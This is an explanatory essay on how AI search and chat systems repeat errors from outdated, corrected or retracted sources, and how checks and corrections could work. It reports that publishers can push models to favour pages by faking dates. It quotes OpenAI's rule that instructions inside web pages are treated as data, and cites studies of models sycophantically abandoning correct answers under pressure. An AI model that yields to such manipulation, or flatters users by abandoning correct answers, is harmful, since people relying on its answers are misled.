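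Dates are also easy to manipulate. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank passages by relevance, then added false publication dates to the same passages and asked again. All seven models moved "newer" passages towards the top. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and question set, and some passages moved as many as 95 places. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the larger ones were less susceptible. But publishers can easily exploit this weakness, since correcting a typo can be enough to reset a page's "last updated" date.

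A page's date can be unintentionally misleading. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting systems, gives the example of a sports match preview that the publisher later replaced with the result. The page keeps its original date, so a filter for pages written before the match lets the result through. The same filter drops every undated page, even those written before the match.

Sometimes a page's date never reaches the model. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) placed test codes in JSON-LD, a block of hidden data that many sites use to record details such as the publication date. The search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned none of the codes. If a site gives the date only in JSON-LD, the model probably receives the page without a date.

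A better rule takes account of how quickly the answer to a question goes out of date. Suppose a page was right when someone wrote it, and a fraction *c* of facts of that kind change each year. Then:

probability that the page is still right after *t* years = (1 − *c*)ᵗ

The year a museum opened doesn't change, so a page from 1986 is as reliable on that point as when it was written. But if half of ongoing vaccine trials end each year, a report that one is under way has a 25 per cent chance of still being right after two years, and almost none after nineteen. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search system based on a similar principle. For questions sensitive to old information, a language model uses the top results and their dates to set an expiry date for that question. The system then treats older documents as possibly out of date and ranks newer ones that answer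 the question above them.

### Errors that somebody has corrected

An expiry date does not help identify an error that was in the text from the start. Gracia tested five models on official corrections to EU law by writing 59 questions about serious errors and asking them without supplying any documents. More than half of the answers gave neither the original version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that gave one of them, 45 per cent gave the original error. Only one of the 295 answers included an admission that the model did not know.

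Gracia then showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum, those four chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

The labels almost gave the answer away, so the result is useful for showing that the larger models could apply a correction once they were told which text it was. This finding needs some caution, because an AI model did nearly all the reading and judging for the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. However, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) supports it. When its researchers removed a marker that identified old facts in an earlier test, the accuracy of the comparison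 systems fell by up to 14 points.

After a publisher corrects a page, AI answers can take time to reflect the change. Chen, Canini and their co-authors changed test pages after AI search services had read them, then asked about the pages again. OpenAI's service gave some updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's services could give the old version for a day or more. The services were reusing stored copies, and the answers did not show how old the copies were. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60 per cent of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

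### Asking a model what it remembers about retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, working offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each article had been retracted. The articles had all attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Retractions are public, permanent and often widely reported, so a model might be expected to remember famous ones.

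| Model | Retracted articles it called "not retracted" |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% |

The models often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction. They seem to have searched the text they were given for a notice, but a retraction happens after publication. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to data fabrication, which the official notice did not mention.

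False alarms were rare. Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 sound articles and found 28 false claims of retraction when the models saw only the title and abstract, and 55 when they saw the full text. However, almost half of the full-text replies were unusable, and a model could avoid all false alarms by always answering "not retracted". Some false alarms were elaborate, and one model invented a complete retraction notice that accused a sound article's authors of plagiarism.

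A model's "no" is weak evidence that an article has not been retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the three models together flagged about 15 per cent of the retracted articles and 0.06 per cent of the usable cases among the sound ones. If those rates held generally, then by Bayes' rule a "yes" would multiply the odds of a retraction by more than 200, but a "no" would multiply them by only 0.85. For obscure papers, a "no" would probably be even weaker evidence.

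Models may also judge a paper by its author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 were his unretracted papers, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes.

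Few users ask about retractions, so in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to assess the quality of 217 articles that were retracted or had raised serious concerns. They repeated the request 30 times for each article. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a concern, and most rated the articles highly.

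### Retractions and tools that can search

A tool that can search could check whether an article has been retracted before citing it. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and autism. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted, and why. The right-hand column counts the articles that each tool included in an overview or list without a warning.

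| Tool | All five answers correct, out of 15 | Cited without warning, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools' databases may not keep up with new retractions. The right-hand column slightly overstates every tool's performance, because a tool that failed to find an article gets the same credit as one that found it and left it out. The paid versions may also have done better.

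Retraction data can greatly reduce how often AI research tools cite retracted papers. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and other sources, and cited only 5 in a later test.

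AI tools are also more likely to catch a retraction that has been widely discussed. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay turned the title of a much-discussed retracted paper on mentorship in science into a question. This time Ai2 ScholarQA, Elicit and several general deep research tools flagged the retraction, while SciSpace, Undermind and others summarised the paper without a warning. A system that finds news reports about a retraction can detect it even if its copy of the paper isn't labelled as retracted, but most retractions never make the news.

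A chatbot may cite few retracted papers only because it makes up references instead. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots to name the study behind each of 93 conclusions from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used a retracted paper in only one answer, but made up a reference in 82.

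AI systems sometimes need to mention retracted papers, since a user may be asking about a scandal or the history of a field. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score that penalises a system for citing retracted work as support without a warning, but not for mentioning it neutrally. A retraction also does not prove that a finding is false, since a plagiarised result, for example, may be true. Among retracted papers that Gracia matched to a scientific training dataset, the notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27 per cent of cases and plagiarism in 11 per cent. A good system would therefore mention the retraction and the reason for it, and look for other evidence.

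### What the system could have known

Copilot could have avoided the bird flu mistake by comparing the page's date, 2006, with the current date. Even without a newer article, it could have described the trial in the past tense. If the page's date had been lost, Copilot could still have searched for the trial's results, since a question about current vaccine research obviously needs recent evidence. The PayPal mistake was almost as easy to avoid, because the company had changed its CEO five months earlier. But if a change happened an hour ago, there may be no page about it yet, and the most a system can do is give the date of its information.

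Whether a system should have caught the error in the EU directive depends on whether the EU had published the corrigendum. Before then, a system could have flagged the one-year rule as doubtful only by comparing the French text with other language versions. Afterwards, the corrected text was available on the EU's legal website, and a system that answers legal questions should have checked for it. When a system answers from a stored copy of a page that the publisher has since corrected, the model cannot detect the change. The company that runs the service chose how long to keep the copy and could have fetched the page again.

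The *Cureus* article was retracted on 30 March 2026. Before then, a system could have detected the hoax only by reading the preprint that the article cited. From then on, checking the article's status would have been enough. An offline model cannot make that check, and its training may have ended before the retraction. But it can disclose that it has no current information, and "I can't check whether this paper has been retracted" would have been a better answer than most of those Thelwall received.

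## How much should a model check before it repeats a claim?

Before the EU corrected its directive on drivers' working time, the French text gave the minimum period for keeping records as one year instead of two. An assistant that quoted it would have given employers a false answer, but the source was the official text of the law, and it is hard to see what more anyone could reasonably have asked of the assistant. The error could still have led an employer to shred eighteen-month-old records that should have been kept for two years.

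### Falsity, fault and repair

People often confuse three questions about errors in AI answers. Whether an answer was false depends only on the facts. Whether the model was at fault depends on what it could have found before answering, and how much work that would have taken. Who must correct the error depends largely on who can still reach the people who relied on the answer. A model can't be guilty in the way a person can, so "fault" here means a failure that the model's developer could reasonably have prevented.

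| Case | False? | At fault? | Correction owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot gives NATO 30 members, from a 2023 story | Yes | Yes, because the story had a date | Yes |
| An assistant quotes the French directive before the EU corrects it | Yes | No | Yes, once the correction is out |
| Gemini cites a shared Gemini chat for a true statement about Greenland | No | Yes, because the chat was no evidence | No, but the citation needs replacing |

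People sometimes have to correct a mistake even when they weren't at fault. A traveller who takes someone else's identical suitcase from the carousel may have been careful, but still has to give it back. The company behind an assistant is in a similar position, because its product gave the user the false answer and the company may be the only party that knows who received it. Treating every correction as an admission of fault would also give companies a reason to delay corrections.

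### Passing the buck

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything we learn by being told. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, describes two rights that many theories of testimony give the hearer. If the claim turns out false, the hearer may complain to the speaker. If someone else challenges the claim, the hearer may refer the challenge back to the speaker, which philosophers call passing the epistemic buck.

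Suppose a station clerk tells Anna that the last train leaves at 23.40, and Anna tells Ben. If Ben doubts it, Anna can answer that the clerk told her, without producing a timetable. If she had guessed the time from the queue of taxis outside, she would have had to defend the guess herself. The philosopher Benjamin McMyler holds that the right to refer a challenge back to the original speaker sets testimony apart from other evidence. Sanford Goldberg argues that this right is compatible even with the stricter view that hearers need their own grounds for trusting a speaker.

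Even if an assistant can pass responsibility for an error back to its source, it can do so only for a claim the source really made, for the time and in the sense the source intended. A faithful answer about the French directive nearly meets this test, because the EU stated the one-year rule as current law and was able to answer a challenge, which it eventually did by publishing a correction. Copilot's answer about NATO fails it, because CBC gave the alliance 30 members in 2023 and only Copilot claimed that it had 30 in 2025. Answers that repeated the bixonimania claims also fail, because the hoax papers stated that they were made up.

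Even then, the assistant is responsible for its choice of source. Ben may accept that the clerk is responsible for the wrong time and still ask Anna why she trusted a clerk from a different station.

The dispute over how much a hearer should check before believing someone is older than AI models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* collects arguments on both sides. Those who favor more checking argue that speakers can deceive and that a hearer who believes every stranger seems gullible. Their opponents reply that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to show that it is generally reliable, and that young children learn from adults long before they can judge whether those adults are reliable.

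Both arguments against checking are much weaker for AI systems. A developer can test thousands of claims from one source, and a search agent can look for a second source in seconds. If people are entitled to trust some claims by default because they could not manage otherwise, that reason does not apply to a system equipped to check them.

### Giving one's word

In Richard Moran's account of testimony, a person who tells you something provides evidence, as a thermometer does, but also assures you that the claim is true and accepts responsibility for it.

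On this view, when Copilot answered in its own voice, it gave an assurance about NATO, not just about CBC's story. If such an answer is false, it breaks that assurance even if it matches the source. Pointing to the source afterwards may explain the mistake but doesn't undo it.

Scholars disagree about whether a machine can give an assurance at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists nine works that hold that chatbots make assertions, and contrasts them with Bernard Williams's view that asserting involves deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes. Nobody has shown that language models decide or believe anything in this sense. But the paper points out that a defender of chatbot assertion could concede all of this and still hold that chatbots make assertions.

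Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious arguments on both sides and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an intermediate category drawn from how children learn to assert. They reject the simpler idea that a chatbot speaks only as a proxy for someone else.

We can assign responsibility for errors without first settling what the model itself is capable of. A departure board at a railway station has no beliefs and promises nothing, but passengers who miss a train because the board was wrong are right to complain to the railway, which put it there for people to rely on. In the same way, an AI company that trains its assistant to write plain, confident sentences invites users to rely on them.

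Companies do try to limit how much users rely on AI answers. Anthropic, for instance, tells users on a help page that the quality of Claude's answers from web searches depends on the underlying sources, and that they should review the ones it cites. This advice is honest, but it appears on a separate page from the answers it qualifies. A user who reads "The maximum dose is 40 mg" sees no qualification, and a general warning elsewhere does not show that this particular sentence needs checking.

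### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for the system to understand this. Applying this standard does not require knowing what a machine believes. The paper calls a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially negligent ones, and honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe.

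The distinction between honesty and negligence matters for inherited errors. A model taken in by the bixonimania papers could pass a test of honesty, because it would be repeating what it "believed". It would fail a test of negligence, because the papers themselves showed that their claims were false. Copilot's NATO answer also fails the negligence test, while the answer based on the uncorrected directive passes.

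The standard has several problems. "Unacceptably likely" doesn't specify how likely, and a 5 per cent chance of error that would be tolerable in a pub quiz would be alarming in a prescription. "Feasible" is just as vague. A model could find almost any error with a hundred more searches, so if feasibility ignored the time and expense of searching, repeating nearly any falsehood would be negligent.

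A developer could also meet the standard without making a useful model. A model that wrote "according to one website" before every claim would state few falsehoods, and a model that never answered would state none. Any such standard therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how helpful the model is.

Someone also has to decide what is false. *Truthful AI* itself warns that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI systems and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger is smallest for facts anyone can look up, such as NATO's membership, and greatest where a government is a party to the dispute. An evaluator controlled by the Kremlin could classify an accurate account of Putin's constitutional changes as a negligent falsehood.

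### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants from its models. The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

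OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is strictest about instructions. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instruction inside them as information, not as a command. Neither developers nor users can switch off this root-level rule. The rule does not establish whether the information is true.

OpenAI's goal is for every factual claim a model makes about the world to be correct. Under that wording, an error copied accurately from a source is still an error. A model that lacks confidence should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. It should also leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. The less certain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more cautious it should be.

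OpenAI also ranks the possible results, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

One of the document's examples shows how hard this is to apply. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and gives 6,972,807, crediting the website Worldometer's version of United Nations data. OpenAI marks the other answer, 6,109,644 from the 2022 census, as a violation because it is probably out of date. The gap is more than 860,000 people, or 14 per cent, which is far too much for a little over two years of growth, so the two sources also differ on the 2022 population. A careful answer would have mentioned this, but the approved one gives a single website's estimate without even rounding it.

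In a better example from OpenAI, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer says that a reason has been reported but that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the reason as fact, and also one that says only that the question is hard to answer. The approved answer would have been even better if it had named the outlet behind the reports.

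OpenAI asks the model to acknowledge a significant error immediately and then correct course or ask for guidance. It doesn't limit this to errors the model could have avoided, so here too the model has a duty to correct errors that aren't its fault.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. Its confidence should match the evidence, even when it contradicts an official body. Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety. Relying on judgement covers more situations than a list of rules could, but it makes failures harder to identify, because reasonable people may disagree about how much scepticism a website deserved.

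These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Neither company gives a formula for when to stop checking.

### A rule for when to check

A simple comparison of costs can fill part of that gap. Let

- *p* be the probability that the source is wrong
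- *d* be the probability that a check would reveal the error, if there is one
- *L* be the harm a false answer would do
- *c* be the cost of the check, including the user's wait

If the model answers at once, the expected harm is *pL*. If it checks first, it pays *c* and still misses a fraction 1 − *d* of the errors, so the expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking gives the lower total when

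*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, with one unit equal to the harm of a wrong trivia answer. For trivia, *L* = 1 and a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.03, which is less than *c*. For a drug dose, with *L* = 1,000, the same check is worth 30, or sixty times *c*, even if both answers come from the same website. A check breaks even when *L* is about 17.

The rule also shows when to stop. If a check finds nothing wrong, the probability of an error falls to

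*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

After one clean check of the drug dose, the chance that it is wrong is about 0.021, and a second check is worth 12.4. The next three are worth 5.0, 2.0 and 0.8. A sixth would be worth only 0.3, so the model should stop after five. Most agents checked far less in the tests with planted pages, where they often stopped at the first ready answer. The calculation assumes that each check is independent. If the next page copied the one before it, *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, is close to zero, and reading that page adds almost nothing.

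The simple rule ignores the damage that checks can do. In the ConflictScore test, a second check corrected about 74 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's wrong answers but made about 3 per cent of its right ones wrong. If those rates held everywhere and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, even a check that took no time or money would make things worse whenever the first answer had more than a 96 per cent chance of being right. For the drug dose, the expected benefit would shrink from 37 to about 9. A developer should therefore measure how often its checks mislead the model before adding more.

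These numbers are hard to estimate. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to *p*, since the agents that read false articles stayed confident while their accuracy fell sharply. The source's past record is a better starting point. *L* depends on what the user will do with the answer, which the model usually can't determine. Someone who asks about a dose may be writing a novel or preparing an injection, so the model should set *L* by the harm that the answer could plausibly do among everyone who asks.

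There is also a conflict of interest. The company pays for the computing in *c*, while the user bears most of *L*, so a company that sets both numbers privately has a reason to make *L* small. (Courts make a similar comparison when they judge negligence, which a later section covers.)

### One policy for millions of answers

A friend who passes on a wrong train time has made one mistake, but a developer sets a policy for many answers and can predict roughly how many will be wrong. If an assistant answers a million dose questions from sources that are wrong 5 per cent of the time, 50,000 answers will rest on an error. Checking every answer once would catch 30,000 of them, preventing 30 million units of harm at a cost of 500,000. The developer can't know which users will get a wrong dose, but it knows some will, so it can't excuse those errors as bad luck.

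For a million different trivia questions, the same policy would prevent 30,000 units of harm and again cost 500,000, so the larger number of answers doesn't by itself justify checking. But many people ask the same question. If one check can serve *N* users, the rule becomes

*N* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With the trivia numbers, a check is worth doing once 17 people want the answer. An assistant could reasonably verify the opening year of the Bob Marley museum once and keep the result, but it would have to recheck facts that change.

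If developers have an assistant hedge every claim instead of checking, the warnings won't help readers, because a warning is useful only if it separates doubtful claims from sound ones. Suppose five out of 100 claims are wrong. If the assistant adds "if my source is correct" to all 100, readers can't tell which five to doubt. If it adds the warning only to ten claims that look doubtful, and three of those are wrong, a claim with a warning has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong and a claim without one about 2 per cent, so readers know which claims to check first.

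OpenAI's ranking supports the same conclusion, since it places a hedged right answer below a confident one. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *h* the value a hedge takes away from a right answer, and *s* the harm it prevents when the answer is wrong. Hedging is worthwhile if *ps* > (1 − *p*)*h*. At *p* = 0.05, *s* must be more than 19 times *h*. A claim about a drug dose easily meets this condition, unlike one about the height of a minor mountain.

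### A warning sign, a lone source and a reputable one

The next table applies the rule to three situations, again with *c* = 0.5. The probabilities are illustrative.

| What the model has found | *p* | *d* | Value of a check, trivia | Value of a check, drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page with a warning sign in the text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81: check | 810: check |
| One source and no others | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02: don't check | 20: check |
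| A reputable source with no sign of error | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006: don't check | 6: check |

A warning sign justifies a check even for trivia. The bixonimania papers include thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, which should have been enough to make a model read the rest. Such a check also takes unusually little effort because the page is already open. If the system split the page into passages and the model never received the warning, the fault lies with the system's design. For health questions, a developer can prevent this by giving the model the whole document.

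When a claim has only one source, a further search may find nothing, and the value of *d* then depends on where the model looks. Another web search for bixonimania in April 2024 would mostly have led back to the hoaxers' own posts. A medical reference work would have been far more informative, because a real disease should be in it. Suppose the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and standard reference works omit only one real disease in twenty. If the disease is missing from all of them, the chance that the claim is false rises to 83 per cent. A failed search is much less informative for the opening date of a small museum. If nine out of ten true dates of this kind appear on only one website, failing to find a second raises the chance of an error only from 20 to 22 per cent.

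The rule determines when to search, but not what to write when the search has failed. If a model has one source for a drug dose and a web search has turned up nothing else, the chance of an error is still about 18 per cent. More searching of the same kind may not be worthwhile, but the model still should not state the dose as fact. It should name the source and say that it found no confirmation, or decline to give a number and suggest asking a pharmacist. For the museum, "According to the museum's website, it opened in 1986" would be enough.

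A source's good reputation makes an error less likely, but an assistant should still check the claim when the harm could be serious. If it finds a dose in a respected medical reference, it should compare that dose with the one in a second reference. If both references are wrong, the assistant was not at fault, but the user is still owed a correction. For a trivia question, the assistant can rely on one respected source.

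The French directive falls between these extremes. Suppose the chance of an error in an official legal text is 1 per cent and the harm to an employer is 100. Before the correction, comparing translations had perhaps a 30 per cent chance of revealing the mistake, so that check was worth 0.3, less than its cost of 0.5. After the correction, a search for amendments had perhaps a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, so that check was worth 0.95. An assistant that gives employers the one-year rule today is therefore at fault, even though it quotes the same text as before.

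## How should an answer be corrected after its source proves wrong?

Suppose an assistant told an employer to keep drivers' records for one year because it had quoted the French version of an EU directive before the EU corrected it. The assistant was not at fault, but the error is still in the conversation, where it can affect later replies. It may also remain in the assistant's memory or a saved report, in the search index, and in the trained model. Fixing one of these does not fix the others, so an assistant that corrects itself in one conversation can make the same mistake in the next.

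### What a good correction contains

Bixonimania is a harder case, because other advice can follow from the false claim. Suppose that in March 2026 an assistant told a user with itchy eyes that bixonimania might be the cause, citing the *Cureus* article. It recommended blue-light glasses, and a visit to an optician if the itching continued. When the user comes back in April, a good correction might be:

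"Last month I wrongly told you that you might have bixonimania. I relied on an article in *Cureus*, which the journal retracted on 30 March. Researchers had invented the disease as an experiment. I suggested blue-light glasses only because of that article, so I withdraw that advice. I still recommend seeing an optician if the itching continues, because itchy eyes have many real causes, such as allergies."

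This correction covers the error, its source, what is now known and what else in the answer depended on the error. An assistant could easily leave out the last part and write only "Sorry, bixonimania is not a recognised condition." That would be true, but the user might still buy the glasses. The correction also keeps the advice about the optician, which did not depend on the article.

The mention of allergies matters because people often go on using a false claim after they have accepted that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a set of experiments, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still blamed the paint or gas when they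 answered questions about the fire. They did so less when the messages gave them another cause, such as arson.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't remove it entirely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse after a delay. An assistant should therefore correct its own mistake promptly.

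Sentence order in a correction seems to matter less. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) compared corrections that opened with the false claim to those that opened with the truth, and found no large or consistent difference. None of these studies tested corrections from AI assistants, but they suggest that a correction should supply a replacement for the false claim and not only deny it.

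### Do models drop a claim when its source is withdrawn?

To write such a correction, a model has to work out which of its conclusions still hold. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

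The models got the first question right every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when it should stay the same. Many seem to have treated the loss of one reason for choosing a candidate as a reason to reject that candidate. Some wrote explanations that left the candidate out of the comparison. Qwen3-14B scored 100 per cent when the answer should change and 17 per cent when it should not, which is close to what a model would get by always changing its answer. Llama-3.1-8B did well in both cases, scoring 97 and 91 per cent.

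The researchers tried three remedies for the cases where the answer should stay the same:

- Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the average from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent.
- Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their average by 8.6 points, but by only 3.2 points across four kinds of task.
- Fine-tuning the same five models on this task raised all of their scores to nearly 99 per cent or more, but improved their average on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points.

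These models are small, and larger ones may do better. Withdrawing everything would be an easy mistake to miss in an assistant, because it looks conscientious. A user whose itchy eyes came from an infection would be worse off if the assistant withdrew the advice to see an optician along with the advice about glasses.

Asking a model to think again is a poor way to find an inherited error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information made correct answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models seldom retract their own wrong answers, and fail to do so when their internal activity indicates that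 they take the answer to be true. A model that has read a convincing false source probably does take its answer to be true, so it needs new evidence, such as a retraction notice.

### Do models also accept false corrections?

If a model accepts every correction, anyone can talk it out of a correct answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. The prompt presented the suggestion either as the user's own or as coming from a reliable authority, such as a textbook or a specialist. In half of the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse.

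| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 tended to resist both false claims and true corrections, while Sonnet 5 tended to accept both. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow trustworthy sources, which the instruction didn't mention. A developer who measures only how often a model accepts false claims could therefore unknowingly make it worse at accepting true corrections.

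Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record. But when a user said that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. Someone who pasted in a fake retraction notice might well persuade them in the same way.

An assistant with web access can look up the article's status, which is better than trusting or dismissing the user. The search can still fail. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) says an evaluation should check separately whether the system found the supporting source, whether the relevant passage reached the model, and whether the model then gave a corrected answer.

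### Saved answers and the reasons behind them

Many assistants carry information from one conversation to the next, and users may reopen saved reports months later. To correct a saved conclusion, a system needs a provenance record, which is a stored list of the sources behind each statement.

Computer scientists worked out how to use such records in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each of its beliefs and, when one belief changes, re-examines every belief that depends on it. Doyle gave a fuller account in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979).

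In the basic version, which Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains, every statement has the label IN or OUT, and two rules set the labels:

- A justification is valid if all the statements it relies on are IN.
- A statement is IN if the system accepts it as a starting point, or if at least one justification for it is valid.

OUT does not mean false. It means that the system currently has no reason to believe the statement.

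Suppose an assistant has saved a report about dark skin around the eyes. Source S1 is the *Cureus* article, and source S2 is a separate survey of patients, made up for this example. The report contains four conclusions:

| Conclusion | Rests on | Before | After S1's retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blue light is linked to bixonimania. | S1 | IN | OUT |
| B. Dark skin around the eyes can cause distress. | S1 or S2 | IN | IN |
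| C. Blue-light glasses would help. | A | IN | OUT |
| D. Doctors should ask these patients about distress. | B | IN | IN |

When the journal retracts S1, the system does the following:

1. It labels S1 OUT.
2. It finds every justification that uses S1 and marks it invalid. A loses its only justification, and B loses one of two.
3. It looks for another valid justification. B still has S2 and stays IN, while A has none and goes OUT.
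4. It repeats the process for anything that rested on A, so C goes OUT. It can leave D alone, because the label on B has not changed.

If the journal later reinstated the article, the system could label S1 IN again, which would restore A and C. A system that had deleted A and C would have to work them out again.

The result depends on how accurately the record shows what each claim rests on. If the survey had copied its claim about distress from the *Cureus* article, the record should show that S2's claim rests on S1, and B and D would then lose their support too. Two pages that cite each other could also keep each other IN after losing their original source. For this reason, McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, requires that a chain of justifications never lead back to its starting point.

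The labels also don't record changes in the strength of support. Suppose S1 and S2 are independent, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and nothing else favours either answer. Together they give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 in favour of B, or a probability of 98.8 per cent. Without S1, the probability falls to 90 per cent. B stays IN, but the report should probably state it less firmly.

For rules like these, McAllester gives a method that takes little computing, since its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the stored network. The hard part today is getting a language model to record the right links.

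### Provenance records in AI memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how much these links help. In their simulated conversations, an agent checks items such as software libraries before publishing them, and remembers which ones passed. In one example, a library passed because a model it used had passed, and the model had passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that somebody has revoked the key, without naming the model or the library. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent still has a record in memory that the library passed.

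When its memory stored only separate facts, the agent published 62 per cent of the items whose problem lay further up the chain of results they depended on, even though every stored record had been true when the system wrote it. When the memory also stored what each result depended on, that share fell to 0.3 per cent, and the agent needed 37 per cent fewer checks than one that checked everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was just as safe but took 32 per cent more checks than tracing these dependencies.

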